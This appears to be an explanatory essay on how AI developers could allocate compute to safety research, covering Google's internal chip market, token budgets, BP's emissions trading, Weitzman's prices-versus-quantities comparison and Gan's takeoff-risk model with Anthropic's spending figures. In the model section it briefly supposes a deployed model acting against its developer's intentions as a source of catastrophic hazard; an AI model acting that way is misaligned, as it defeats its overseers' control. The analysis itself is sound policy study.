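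In the new system, administrators give each team an income of credits, and a program bids for the team's jobs in order of priority. The market recalculates prices about once a minute. Each team gets as many chips as it requested or as many as its bid can buy, whichever is fewer. Suppose three teams compete for 100 chips. The first bids 60 credits and the second 40, and both want as many chips as they can get. The third bids 20 credits but needs only 5 chips. The price settles at about 1.05 credits per chip, and the teams get 57, 38 and 5 chips. The third team pays for its 5 chips and keeps the rest of its credits.

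Google's top administrators also give each business unit a weight, which sets its total purchasing power. If a unit doubles the credits it issues, each credit buys half as much. A unit's administrator can therefore give a safety team more chips only by taking purchasing power from the unit's other teams. If the safety team were its own unit, the company's top administrators would decide its purchasing power.

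Sivan and colleagues compare two pools of hundreds of thousands of chips each, all of the same type. On average, 93 percent of the chips in the market pool were busy, compared with 75 percent in the pool with fixed allocations. Much of the work in the fixed pool was opportunistic, meaning it used spare chips regardless of the company's priorities. Excluding opportunistic work, about 87 percent of the chips were busy in the market pool and 42 percent in the fixed pool.

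The comparison comes from Google employees who helped build the system, and the pools may have differed in other ways. A busy chip also isn't necessarily doing valuable work. But part of the gain clearly comes from spare chips that Google keeps in case customer traffic surges. Training jobs can use them in the meantime because the market can return them within minutes. Over ten weeks, these and other temporarily available chips added at least 25 percent to the market's capacity. A safety team whose jobs can tolerate interruptions would benefit from the extra supply even if its share of credits stayed the same.

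Google's market charges for training in general, and its published results don't separate safety research from other work, so they can't show whether safety teams got more or less compute under the market than they had through negotiation.

### Tokens and the split between safety and capability

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute, and its teams bid for them with tokens that have no other use. Capability teams hold 90 tokens, safety teams hold 10, and every team spends all it has. The price is one token per unit, so safety teams get 10 units. If a safety team then discovers that its next experiment would be ten times as valuable as anyone thought, safety teams still get 10 units, because they have no more tokens to bid.

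The company therefore sets the split between safety and capability when it issues the tokens. Some academic designs tie budgets to assigned shares. In the auction described in *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), each participant's budget equals its assigned share multiplied by the number of rounds. Gan's reference allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. A company could issue tokens in those proportions, but doing so would provide no evidence that 5 percent is the right share for safety.

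Tokens do help teams decide what to run and when. Suppose capability teams receive 90 tokens and the safety team receives 10 every week, to spend on 100 units of compute, and the safety team expects a new model to study in the second week. If it saves its first 10 tokens, capability teams get all 100 units in the first week at 0.9 tokens each. In the second week, the teams spend 110 tokens on 100 units, and the safety team's 20 tokens buy about 18 units. The safety team gives up 10 units when it has little use for them and gains about 8 when they matter more, which a fixed weekly quota without trading would not allow.

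Sivan and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions a market like this allocates compute so that no change would help one team without hurting another. The proof works for any division of the budgets, so it would apply equally if safety started with 1 token or with 50. It assumes that teams can predict their needs and that no team is large enough to affect the price. The second assumption fails if a capability group holds 90 percent of the tokens.

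A company can easily give safety teams more compute by issuing them more tokens. If it gives them 20 tokens and the other teams keep their 90, the price rises to 1.1 tokens per unit and safety gets 18.2 units. Safety would need 22.5 tokens to get 20 units. Sivan and colleagues consider it an advantage that administrators can do this without deciding which team should lose chips. This makes the decision less contentious, but capability teams still lose 8 to 10 units because the price rises.

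The outcome is different if teams can spend their budgets on things other than compute. With real money, a safety team could postpone a hire to buy compute for an urgent experiment. Capability teams could leave money unspent when compute cost more than their next experiment was worth. The split would then depend partly on the value of the work, although a team with a small budget could still be outbid on a very important experiment.

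### BP's price on emissions

In the late 1990s, the oil company BP wanted its business units to count the harm from greenhouse gases, which also had no established market price. It limited the company's total emissions, gave each unit permits, and let the units trade them.

Nicholls reports in *Oil firms learn trading lessons* that BP's emissions trading scheme began in 1998 as a pilot with 12 units and had grown to 112 by 2001. The company-wide limit fell by 2 percent a year. A unit that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. The price of a permit would then show the cost of avoiding another tonne of emissions under the limit. It would not measure the damage a tonne does, which BP didn't have to estimate to run the scheme.

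BP aimed to cut emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, and it met that target by the end of 2001. But trading may have contributed little. Victor and House (2006), in *BP's emissions trading system*, interviewed managers and traders and found that the scheme worked mainly by making people aware of ways to cut emissions that also saved money. Units traded permits without exchanging money, and a BP manager told Nicholls that tax authorities might have seen payments between countries as a way to avoid tax. Emissions targets did affect managers' pay, as one part of their performance scorecards.

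The average permit price rose from $7.60 a tonne in 2000 to $36 in 2001 because units expected a shortage that never came. The same BP manager said there had been no "real price discovery" without real money, but he believed the company would have met its target more slowly without trading. Both claims can be true, since a scheme can draw attention to a problem even if its prices mean little.

An AI developer could copy BP's scheme by limiting the total risk from its research and requiring teams to hold permits for the risk they create. But BP could measure emissions in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Nobody can measure how much a capability experiment adds to the probability of a catastrophe. A developer could instead charge for something it can count, such as hours of internet access for AI agents, but an hour may be much more dangerous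 with a strong model than with a weak one. Compute for safety research is easy to count, but a team can use a lot of it without reducing risk.

### A price or a reserved quota

A company that wants more safety compute can reserve a quota for it or charge for compute so that other teams use less. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two methods in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), for the case where a planner knows less about costs than the people who bear them.

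If management wants capability teams to give up about 10 units of compute a month for safety, it can order them to give up exactly 10 or offer them a price for each unit they release. Management doesn't know how much a unit is worth to capability research in a given month, but the teams do. With a price, they release more compute in months when it is worth less to them, whereas a quota gives safety 10 units every month.

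Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price over the quota is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which measures how much the value of compute to capability teams varies. C″ is how quickly the marginal cost rises as those teams give up more compute. B″ is how quickly the marginal value of safety compute changes as safety gets more of it, and it is negative if that value falls. The price is better when the marginal cost to capability teams rises faster than the marginal value to safety falls.

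For example, suppose the 10th unit is worth 5 to safety and costs capability teams 5 on average. The cost rises by 0.5 with each further unit and is 2 higher in half of all months and 2 lower in the other half, so σ² is 4. At a price of 5, the teams release 6 units in the high-cost months and 14 in the low-cost months. The payments only move tokens within the company, so they don't affect the total value.

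| Value of another unit of safety compute | Average advantage of the price over the quota |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 per unit | 3.2 |
| Falls by 2 per unit | −12 |
| Falls by 0.1 per unit, and is 2 higher or lower in the same months as the cost | −4.8 |

In the first row, safety teams have many small projects of similar value, so having 6 units one month and 14 the next does little harm. In the second row, the teams have a fixed programme that needs about 10 units. With 6, they have to drop important experiments, and with 14, they have little use for the extra 4.

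The last row departs from the formula, which assumes that the value of safety compute does not vary with its cost. At an AI developer, the two could well rise together. A much stronger new model can make the next capability experiment more valuable and studying the model's dangers more urgent. A price would then take compute away from safety teams just when they needed it most. If the value of safety compute is uncertain but unrelated to its cost, the uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison, because neither method responds to it.

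These considerations favour reserving a quota for the core of a safety programme, such as experiments that must run on every new model. A price suits additional small projects better, since they can wait for a month when compute is cheap. Large training runs need a separate decision in any case, because a price per unit can fail when work cannot be divided.

A company can also let safety teams trade their quota. If a unit costs 2 tokens during the day and half a token at night, a team that sells one daytime unit can buy four at night.

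### Exaggerated requests, relabelled projects and overrides

When compute is free, teams have a reason to ask for more than they need. If executives usually grant half of each request, a team that needs 20 units learns to ask for 40, and an honest team that asks for 20 gets 10. A price discourages this because the team has to pay for the extra units. But if the company issues tokens to pay for compute, teams can still exaggerate the importance of their work to get more of them, and they benefit for as long as the tokens keep coming.

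Teams also learn to exploit the market. Stokely and colleagues saw Google's teams look for ways to profit from price differences from one auction to the next, so the company designed a budgeting process that discouraged hoarding and overestimating. Users of another computing market split single bids into several to manipulate the auction, according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*. Shneidman and colleagues warn that artificial currencies can lose value as new users arrive with fresh credit, or become scarce when people hoard them.

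Hoarding is hard to distinguish from sensible planning. While a safety team saves tokens for three months to run one large experiment, it looks like a team that doesn't need its budget. The company could ask teams to register what they are saving for, and agree not to cut a registered team's token income before the experiment has run.

Lower prices for safety work would encourage teams to label other work as safety research. If safety compute costs half a token per unit and other compute costs one, a team with 10 tokens can run 20 units of a mixed project by calling it safety research, but only 10 by calling it capability research. Separate safety tokens could be misused in a similar way, since a product manager could ask the safety team to pay for tests that the product needs anyway. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the decision should decide which projects qualify.

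Managers can also override the price when they don't like the result. Victor and House found that BP's managers let the market work only until it cost more than the company would tolerate. At Shell, which ran a voluntary scheme at about the same time, some units persuaded the company to give them extra permits halfway through. A Shell executive told Nicholls that this destabilised the system, because other units saw that they could get more by asking.

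Google's market has a formal procedure for taking chips back when customers need them. The remaining chips become more expensive, which spreads the loss across all teams. In the token example, if the company moved 40 of the 100 units to customers, the price would rise to 1.67 tokens and safety's 10 tokens would buy only 6 units. Safety research would lose 40 percent of its compute without any manager deciding to cut it. A reserved quota of 10 units would prevent this unless managers overrode it, which they would have to do openly. The company could then require them to record the 4 units as a loan and return them by a fixed date.

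## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A reserved quota or an internal price can give safety research more compute, but that leaves less for some other use. The developer can take the compute from customers, which reduces the services it provides now but keeps capability research on schedule, or from capability research, which delays stronger models but leaves customers' share unchanged. Gan calls these the two funding sources, and compares how much taking compute from each lowers the probability of catastrophe for a given loss of customer services.

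In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers means giving up less than taking it from capability research, provided customers can use the chips freed when that research ends. If they can't, taking it from capability research means giving up less. Changing the assumptions by amounts well within the range of reasonable opinion can reverse either result.

### How the model works

Gan imagines a regulator who decides how one developer divides its compute during the takeoff period, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Capability research gets a share x of all compute, safety research gets s and customers get i, so

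x + s + i = 1.

The total stock of compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε.

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up work on still better ones. The exponent ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so a developer that halves its compute for capability research still advances at 71 percent of its previous pace.

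Growth in the developer's stock of chips shortens the delay further, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels of capability. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving capability research's share of compute throughout would extend it by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if the stock did not grow.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

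dS/dt = σ · [½ + ½√(s/0.05)].

Safety knowledge S multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S), so raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard. With a safety share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1 and S grows by σ = 0.086 a month, enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. The first ½ in the bracket represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the developer learns from models already in use. The rest comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Tripling the safety share to 15 percent speeds up learning by only 37 percent.

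The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the risk per month of staying at capability F, because a model in use has new chances every month to act against its developer's intentions. The term k(F) is the risk per step of progress. Training a stronger model can be dangerous in itself, and this risk is the same whether the step takes a week or a year. A developer that takes two months instead of one to reach the next level doubles its exposure to the monthly risk but runs the same step risk, before allowing for any safety knowledge it gains in the extra month.

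The cumulative hazard H is the hazard added up over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39.

The value of customer services rises with the square root of the customers' compute multiplied by the model's quality, which improves tenfold by the end of the period. Gan discounts later services by 3 percent a year.

The regulator looks for the lowest cumulative hazard within two limits. The first, the service budget, caps the services that customers may lose. In the main comparisons, it is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period at full speed, or about 2.1 months' worth. The regulator could use all of it by lowering the customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent, a 22 percent cut, because services scale with the square root of compute. The second limit is that no level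 of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which represents the risk that a rival overtakes the developer. This limit has no effect in the main comparisons, where no allocation causes a delay of more than 5.5 months.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan's reference case, called "full speed," takes several of its inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has proposed rules for slowing it.

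| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | The example's figure for a stricter safety regime, which Gan treats as a pause |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement of how long a rival needs to catch up |
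| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, with Anthropic's spending as a fast case |
| Shares for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Gan's assumption, set beside Anthropic's disclosures |
| Rise in research productivity and model quality | Tenfold each | Gan's assumption |
| Hazard that accrues per month rather than per step | Half | Gan's assumption |
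| Hazard in the second half of capability progress | Three-quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Service budget and discount rate | 11.5% and 3% a year | Gan's policy settings |

The model depends heavily on the 40 percent figure, because Gan uses it to set σ, the productivity of safety research. The figure implies that one year of safety research at 5 percent of compute, with no change in capability, would cut the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. If safety research would achieve less than that in a year, the benefits of all of Gan's allocations would be smaller.

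The 75 percent figure matters less for the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation for 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the pause cuts the cumulative hazard by the same proportion each time. Lowering the figure shrinks all the hazards by a common factor, so the source with the lower hazard stays the same. Two people who disagree about whether catastrophe is likely could therefore agree about where extra safety compute should come from, at least for a given service budget.

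### What each source buys and costs

Gan compares the two sources at the allocation described earlier, where customers have given up the full service budget to raise safety's share to 14.77 percent. Capability research still has 50 percent of compute, and the regulator can take one more percentage point for safety from either source.

Taking the point from customers lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.033 and causes no delay. Taking it from capability research gives safety the same amount of compute and delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. The extra time lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability, which removes another 0.010 of hazard. But the developer also spends longer at each level, which adds back 0.002. On balance, taking the point from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers.

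Slower progress reduces risk here only because Gan assumes that safety research is productive. If it were a tenth as productive, the longer exposure would add 0.009 to the hazard and the extra knowledge would remove less than 0.006, so slowing capability research would do less for safety than taking the compute from customers. The two options are equally safe when productivity is about 16 percent of its baseline value. If nobody learned anything about safety, moving compute from capability research to safety research would make a catastrophe more likely, because the developer would spend more months exposed to the same dangers.

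Customers also lose different amounts of service depending on whether the compute comes from them or from capability research. Gan measures services in index units, and customers receive 31.3 of them during the takeoff period at full speed. If a point of compute comes from customers, they lose 0.39 units. If it comes from capability research, they lose 0.30 units because better models arrive later, plus an amount that depends on what they gain when the period ends.

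At that moment, the model no longer needs capability research, which frees half of the developer's compute. In one case, which Gan calls full redeployment, customers can use all of the freed compute immediately, and their share rises to 95 percent. Each day of delay then keeps a large amount of compute from them. In the other case, no redeployment, customers can never use more than 45 percent, perhaps because the developer built the remaining capacity for training and it serves customers poorly. Delay then keeps much less compute from them.

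The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute to safety.

| | From customers | From capability research, full redeployment | From capability research, no redeployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (months) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard removed per index unit | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

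The deciding figures are in the last row, which shows how much the probability of catastrophe falls for every 1 percent of takeoff-period services given up. The probability falls by about 1.1 percentage points when the compute comes from customers. When the compute comes from capability research, the probability falls by about 0.8 points under full redeployment and 1.5 points under no redeployment.

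### The 63.5 percent threshold

Between these two cases there is a customer share at which both sources are equally good. Taking a point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers, so capability research is the better source as long as the resulting loss is less than 1.25 times the 0.393 units that customers would lose directly, or 0.491 units. The later arrival of better models already accounts for 0.297 units, which leaves 0.195 units for finishing 0.112 months late, or 1.74 units per month of delay.

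Just before the end of the period, customers receive about 5.08 units a month. Taking compute from capability research therefore loses less value than taking it from customers if finishing would raise that flow by less than 1.74 units, or 34 percent. Because value grows with the square root of compute, a 34 percent rise takes about 1.8 times as much compute. Customers have 35.2 percent of compute before the finish, so the break-even share afterwards is 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Finishing raises the flow by 64 percent under full redeployment, well above the break-even rise, and by only 13 percent under no redeployment.

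The total stock of compute is eight times larger after 18 months, so customers who had 45 percent of the original stock would have to find uses for more than 11 times as many chips to reach the 63.5 percent threshold, and for almost 17 times as many to reach 95 percent. They would also have much better models to run on those chips, but nobody knows whether demand would grow that fast.

The effect of a delay also depends on why customers need time to use the extra compute. If they start expanding their use only when the finished model arrives, an earlier finish brings the whole expansion forward. Customers therefore lose more from a delay when the expansion takes 6 to 24 months than when it is immediate. But if their capacity depends on the calendar, for instance because businesses need years to reorganise their work, they gain less from an earlier finish. Gan assumes this capacity rises steadily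 from 45 percent of compute at the start of the takeoff period to 100 percent at some later date. If that date is more than 53.5 months away, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers.

Gan's comparison also requires the same arrangements after the finish for every allocation. Suppose customers could use all the free compute, but the regulator assumed they would go back to 45 percent once the period ended. A developer that stopped just short of the end could then serve them better than one that had finished. When Gan tested this case, the best allocation with one change of shares cut capability research to 2 percent halfway through and gave customers 93 percent. The probability of catastrophe fell to 38.6 percent, but only because the assumption made delay advantageous. Anyone who builds a similar model should check for this error, which could make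 slowing down appear to have almost no downside.

At the baseline budget, the choice of source has little effect on the probability of catastrophe. If shares stay constant, taking all the extra compute from customers lowers the probability from 75 to 57.7 percent, and under full redeployment no other constant split does better. Under no redeployment, the best constant split keeps customers' share at 45 percent, cuts capability research to 40.7 percent and delays the finish by 1.2 months. This lowers the probability to 54.8 percent, less than three points below the result of taking everything from customers. The improvement shrinks to about one point if the regulator can also vary the shares over time.

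### What reverses the answer

The next table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes. If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research is the better source of compute even under full redeployment. If it is below customers' share under no redeployment, customers are the better source in both cases.

| Changed assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source, full redeployment | Cheaper source, no redeployment |
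|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% | Customers | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers | Customers |
| Progress responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research | Capability research |
| Progress responds in proportion to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers | Customers |
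| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers | Customers |
| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% | Capability research | Capability research |

A developer loses less time by giving up one percentage point of its compute from capability research if it starts with a larger share there. At a starting share of 50 percent, a point is one-fiftieth of its research compute, and giving it up causes a delay of 0.11 months. At 65 percent, a point is one sixty-fifth, and the delay is 0.09 months. The answer to whether customers or capability research should give up the compute changes if the starting share is above 64 percent under full redeployment, or below 42 percent under no redeployment.

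The cheaper source also depends on the exponent ε. If capability research depends mostly on good ideas and researchers' time, ε is low and a cut in compute delays it very little. If progress depends heavily on the amount of compute, ε is high and the same cut causes a longer delay. In both cases, capability research is the cheaper source when ε is below 0.31, and customers are the cheaper source when it is above 0.85. Gan assumes ½ and doesn't estimate the true value. A developer could get some evidence by comparing the progress of similar research teams that received different amounts of compute, although the teams with more compute might also have had better projects.

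If most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, or if extra safety compute has weak returns, then extra compute adds little knowledge. Capability research is still a better source of that compute than customers, because slowing it gives safety researchers more time to learn. A developer whose safety research is limited by time rather than compute should therefore be more willing to slow capability research, provided that the safety research is productive enough to justify longer exposure to risk.

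How much customers value extra services may matter most. If value rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan, doubling customers' compute raises its value by 41 percent. If value rises with the fourth root instead, doubling adds only 19 percent, so customers gain much less from the compute that becomes free at the finish. The threshold rises to 240 percent, and the best constant split under full redeployment cuts capability research to 37.9 percent. If value rises with the power ¾, doubling adds 68 percent, the threshold falls to 42.9 percent, and all the extra safety compute should come from customers in both cases.

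Some evidence suggests that the value of extra services falls very quickly. Gan cites estimates by Mert Demirer and colleagues that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens (the units in which developers bill for text) is just above one, so when the price falls by 10 percent, customers buy only slightly more than 10 percent more. If prices reflect what the last token is worth to customers, this implies a power close to zero. With a power of 0.1, the threshold is almost 60,000 percent, and taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use.

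These estimates support taking the compute from capability research, but they aren't conclusive. Customers need time to find new uses for cheap tokens, so their response over several years could be much larger than over a few months. Models in the takeoff period would also be able to do entirely different work. Still, Gan chose the square root partly for convenience, and the evidence suggests it overstates what customers gain from extra compute.

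A larger service budget favours taking compute from capability research, for a related reason. As the regulator takes more compute from customers, each further point hurts them more. At a budget of 30.2 percent, customers are down to 22 percent of compute, and capability research becomes the better source even under full redeployment. With a budget of 34.5 percent, the best constant split cuts capability research from 50 to 48.3 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.07 percentage points. With a budget of 69.1 percent, it cuts capability research to 37.7 percent and lowers the probability by 3.3 points. The corresponding reduction under no redeployment is 11.2 points.

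The assumed probability of catastrophe can indirectly affect whether customers or capability research should give up compute. Someone who puts the probability at 75 percent would probably accept a much larger loss of services than someone who puts it at 5 percent. The first person might therefore want to slow capability research, while the second would take a smaller amount of compute from customers, even though they agree on everything else in the model.

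Other assumptions matter less. The threshold stays between about 59 and 67 percent when Gan changes the length of the takeoff period, the growth of compute, the effect of the pause, or how hazard builds up. It rises to at most 66.2 percent if danger continues after the takeoff period, because both sources leave behind knowledge that also reduces the later danger.

### Anthropic's accounts and the 64 percent line

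Gan uses these results to argue that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. According to Anthropic's S-1, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That is above the 64 percent threshold past which capability research is the cheaper source in Gan's model, regardless of what customers can use later. But the 73 percent doesn't measure spending on capability research.

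It includes free users, who count as customers here because they lose services when the developer takes away their compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that leaving them out lowers the minimum to 66 percent. Safety research accounts for about 4 percentage points of that, which leaves roughly 62 percent, below Gan's threshold.

The figure is even less certain because some of Anthropic's internal use has nothing to do with research. If tasks such as drafting contracts used 5 percent of its compute, the 62 percent would fall to 57. But before that subtraction, 62 percent is a minimum, because Anthropic may have spent less on serving paying and free users than these figures assume. The true share of capability research could therefore be above or below 64 percent, and Gan acknowledges that the accounts can't rule out a lower share.

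The accounts also record dollars rather than chip-hours, and Anthropic pays very different prices for similar capacity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Suppose customers account for 27 percent of spending, but their chips cost 50 percent more per hour than other chips because Anthropic rents expensive capacity to meet sudden demand. Customers would then use only about 20 percent of the chip-hours. If research used the expensive chips, the share of spending would understate customers' share of chip-hours.

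Even a precise share would soon be out of date. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By the same accounting, at most $2.8 billion of that went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 62 percent for other uses. Epoch AI had earlier estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research that year and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts training and research at 60 percent.

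Under Gan's rule, Anthropic's 2025 figures favored taking the compute from customers under full redeployment, but a few months later its 2026 figures favored taking it from capability research. OpenAI's figures moved in the opposite direction, with research and development falling from about three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A regulator could hardly change the source of the compute every time a developer published new accounts. Gan's model also assumes that the shares at full speed stay the same for 18 months, which neither company's record supports.

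The 64 percent threshold assumes that everything else stays at the baseline. If capability research has 65 percent of compute but ε is 0.85 instead of ½, taking a percentage point from it delays the finish by 0.11 months, as in the baseline, and customers would probably be the better source again under full redeployment. If customers gain less from extra compute than the square root implies, capability research could be the better source at a much lower share.

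Gan also argues that Anthropic's customers are already rationed, because they want more compute than the company can supply. That seems to be a reason not to take even more from them. But customers who are short of compute could probably also use a lot of what becomes free when capability research ends, so they would gain more from finishing it sooner. To tell which effect is larger, one would need to know how many more chips customers would use at current prices, and Anthropic hasn't published that.

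A stronger argument starts from Anthropic's choice not to move compute from research to inference, even though it could then sell more inference. Gan infers that the company values the last unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic much more than society. A regulator who ignored this private benefit and counted the risk of catastrophe would value capability research less than the company does. This is a good reason to suspect that research has too much compute relative to customers, whether its share is 57 or 73 percent, but it doesn't establish how much compute should move.

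### One developer, no prices and assumed hazards

Gan's paper is a single-author working paper. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft under Gan's direction, and Gan checked the output and takes responsibility for it. Readers can easily reproduce several main results from the published formulas, including the threshold and the delay from halving capability research. The best allocations come from numerical searches, which are much harder to verify by hand. Gan repeated the searches from different starting points and checked the underlying calculations with other methods, but doesn't claim to have found the best possible allocation in every case.

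No such check can show whether the assumed hazards are right. Gan built them to reproduce the 75 and 40 percent judgements, so the model's agreement with those numbers is no evidence that the hazards are correct. The threshold barely changes under the other hazard patterns Gan tried, but in all of them Gan assumes that safety knowledge gained with today's models keeps its full value for much stronger ones. If a lot of that knowledge became useless as models got stronger, extra safety compute and extra time would both bring less benefit.

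The model has only one developer and represents the rival only as the 12-month limit. Within that limit, a developer that slows down loses only the services it would have provided. A real developer that slowed its capability research alone would also lose ground to its rivals, as in Gan's separate model of competition. The best constant split under no redeployment causes a delay of 1.2 months, so a developer acting alone might prefer to take the compute from customers even where Gan's threshold favours taking it from capability research. A rule that slowed every developer equally would remove most of this objection.

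The model also omits a financial cost of taking compute from customers. Gan measures services with an index rather than in revenue, and assumes that the stock of compute grows at the same rate however much customers receive. But developers pay for new chips partly out of sales, so a large cut in customers' compute could leave a developer with much less money for chips a year or two later, when safety research would also need them. Slowing capability research would also reduce revenue if customers left for a rival with a better model, and Gan's index can't be used to determine which loss would be larger.

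## When to spend compute on safety, and how to decide under uncertainty

A regulator that has decided how many services customers may lose for the sake of safety must also decide when they should lose them. Safety research could get a large share of compute at first and less later, a constant share, or very little until stronger models can do most of the research. In Gan's model, spending early is much better. For the same loss of services, a constant safety share lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 57.7 percent, while a share that starts high and then falls lowers it to 51.0 percent. The main reason to doubt this result is that AI models are becoming useful safety researchers, so an hour of compute may yield more safety findings next year than today.

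### Why early knowledge is worth more

In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers all later hazard, so its shadow value equals the hazard still ahead, which can only fall over time. At full speed, the hazard adds up to 1.39 over the takeoff period. A discovery that cuts later hazard by 1 percent therefore removes 0.0139 if researchers make it at the start, 0.0104 if they make it after a quarter of the hazard has passed, and almost nothing if they make it on the last day.

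Meanwhile, each percentage point of compute becomes more valuable to customers, because it contains more chips and those chips run better models. By Gan's formulas, capability growing at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway to the end point and three more to finish. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in those last three months. By month 15, the value of new safety knowledge has fallen by only a quarter, while the value of a percentage point of compute to customers has risen about fourfold. In this scenario, spending compute on safety early is attractive mainly because customers lose so little by it.

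The best plan equalises the marginal values of safety compute and customer compute at every date. From this, Gan derives how the ratio of the safety share s to the customer share i changes over time:

growth rate of s/i = 2g − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μ·dF/dt.

Here g is the growth rate of safety research's productivity, λ is the current hazard and A is the hazard still ahead. G is the growth rate of the compute stock, r is the discount rate, and μ·dF/dt is the growth rate of model quality. In the baseline, g is zero, compute grows by 11.6 percent a month and the discount rate is 0.25 percent a month. Compute growth and discounting alone make the ratio fall by about 10.5 percent a month, and the shrinking hazard and better models make it fall faster. The formula applies only while both shares can move freely, which ends once safety research reaches its minimum share of 5 percent.

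### What a front-loaded plan looks like

The simplest front-loaded plan changes the shares once. Safety research gets 25.8 percent of compute for roughly the first twelve months and 5 percent for the last six, while customers' share rises from 24.2 percent to 45 percent. Capability research keeps 50 percent throughout, so no model is delayed. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52.1 percent. A twelve-stage plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety research lowers it to 51.0 percent, so a single change achieves most of the gain.

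Under the simple front-loaded plan, customers lose 27 percent of their services in the first twelve months. But those months account for only about 43 percent of the services in the whole period, so the overall loss is 11.5 percent, the same as with a constant safety share of 14.8 percent. At month 15, when the most dangerous stretch begins, the hazard is about 18 percent lower than under the constant share. The front-loaded plan also uses about 5 percent fewer chip-hours of safety research, because the developer has far fewer chips in the first year.

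Front-loading helps less when the service budget is larger. The table shows the probability of catastrophe when all the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers.

| Service budget | Constant safety share | Twelve stages |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

At the largest budget, a constant share already takes nearly all the customers' compute, so front-loading can take little more early on. The absolute advantage of front-loading is also smaller if the danger is smaller. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, an 11.5 percent budget lowers it to 16.3 percent with a constant share and 13.8 percent with twelve stages.

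A regulator that also slows capability research should mostly do that early too. If the budget is 34.5 percent and customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end, the best twelve-stage plan cuts capability research most at the start. It restores capability research to 50 percent once capability is 15 percent of the way to the end point, and lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further two percentage points. The early cut gives safety researchers more time before every later stage, while the developer spends longer only at the least dangerous capability levels.

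A real developer would struggle to follow the twelve-stage plan. The developer would have to raise safety research's share of compute from 5 percent to more than a third all at once, and its safety teams might not have enough experiments ready to use the added compute. Gan's model leaves out hiring and preparation. A developer that expects a takeoff period should therefore build up its safety teams before it begins, which also means spending early.

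The model also measures safety research by its share of compute. A 10 percent share at month 12 has four times as many chips as a 10 percent share at the start, but in the model both produce the same amount of knowledge. This makes sense if safety experiments have to grow along with the models they study. It makes less sense for a project that needs 1,000 chips whenever it happens, because those chips would be a large share of compute early on and a small one later.

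Early spending has a practical advantage that isn't in the model, because nobody can take back the knowledge it produces. A developer that promises to spend later has to keep that promise just when compute is most valuable to its other teams. Such a promise may do little to protect a safety team, as with OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

### The case for waiting

A developer might still learn more by saving some compute for later. Stronger models can do more of the research, and some dangerous failures may not appear in weaker models, so researchers who start early could spend their compute on the wrong problems.

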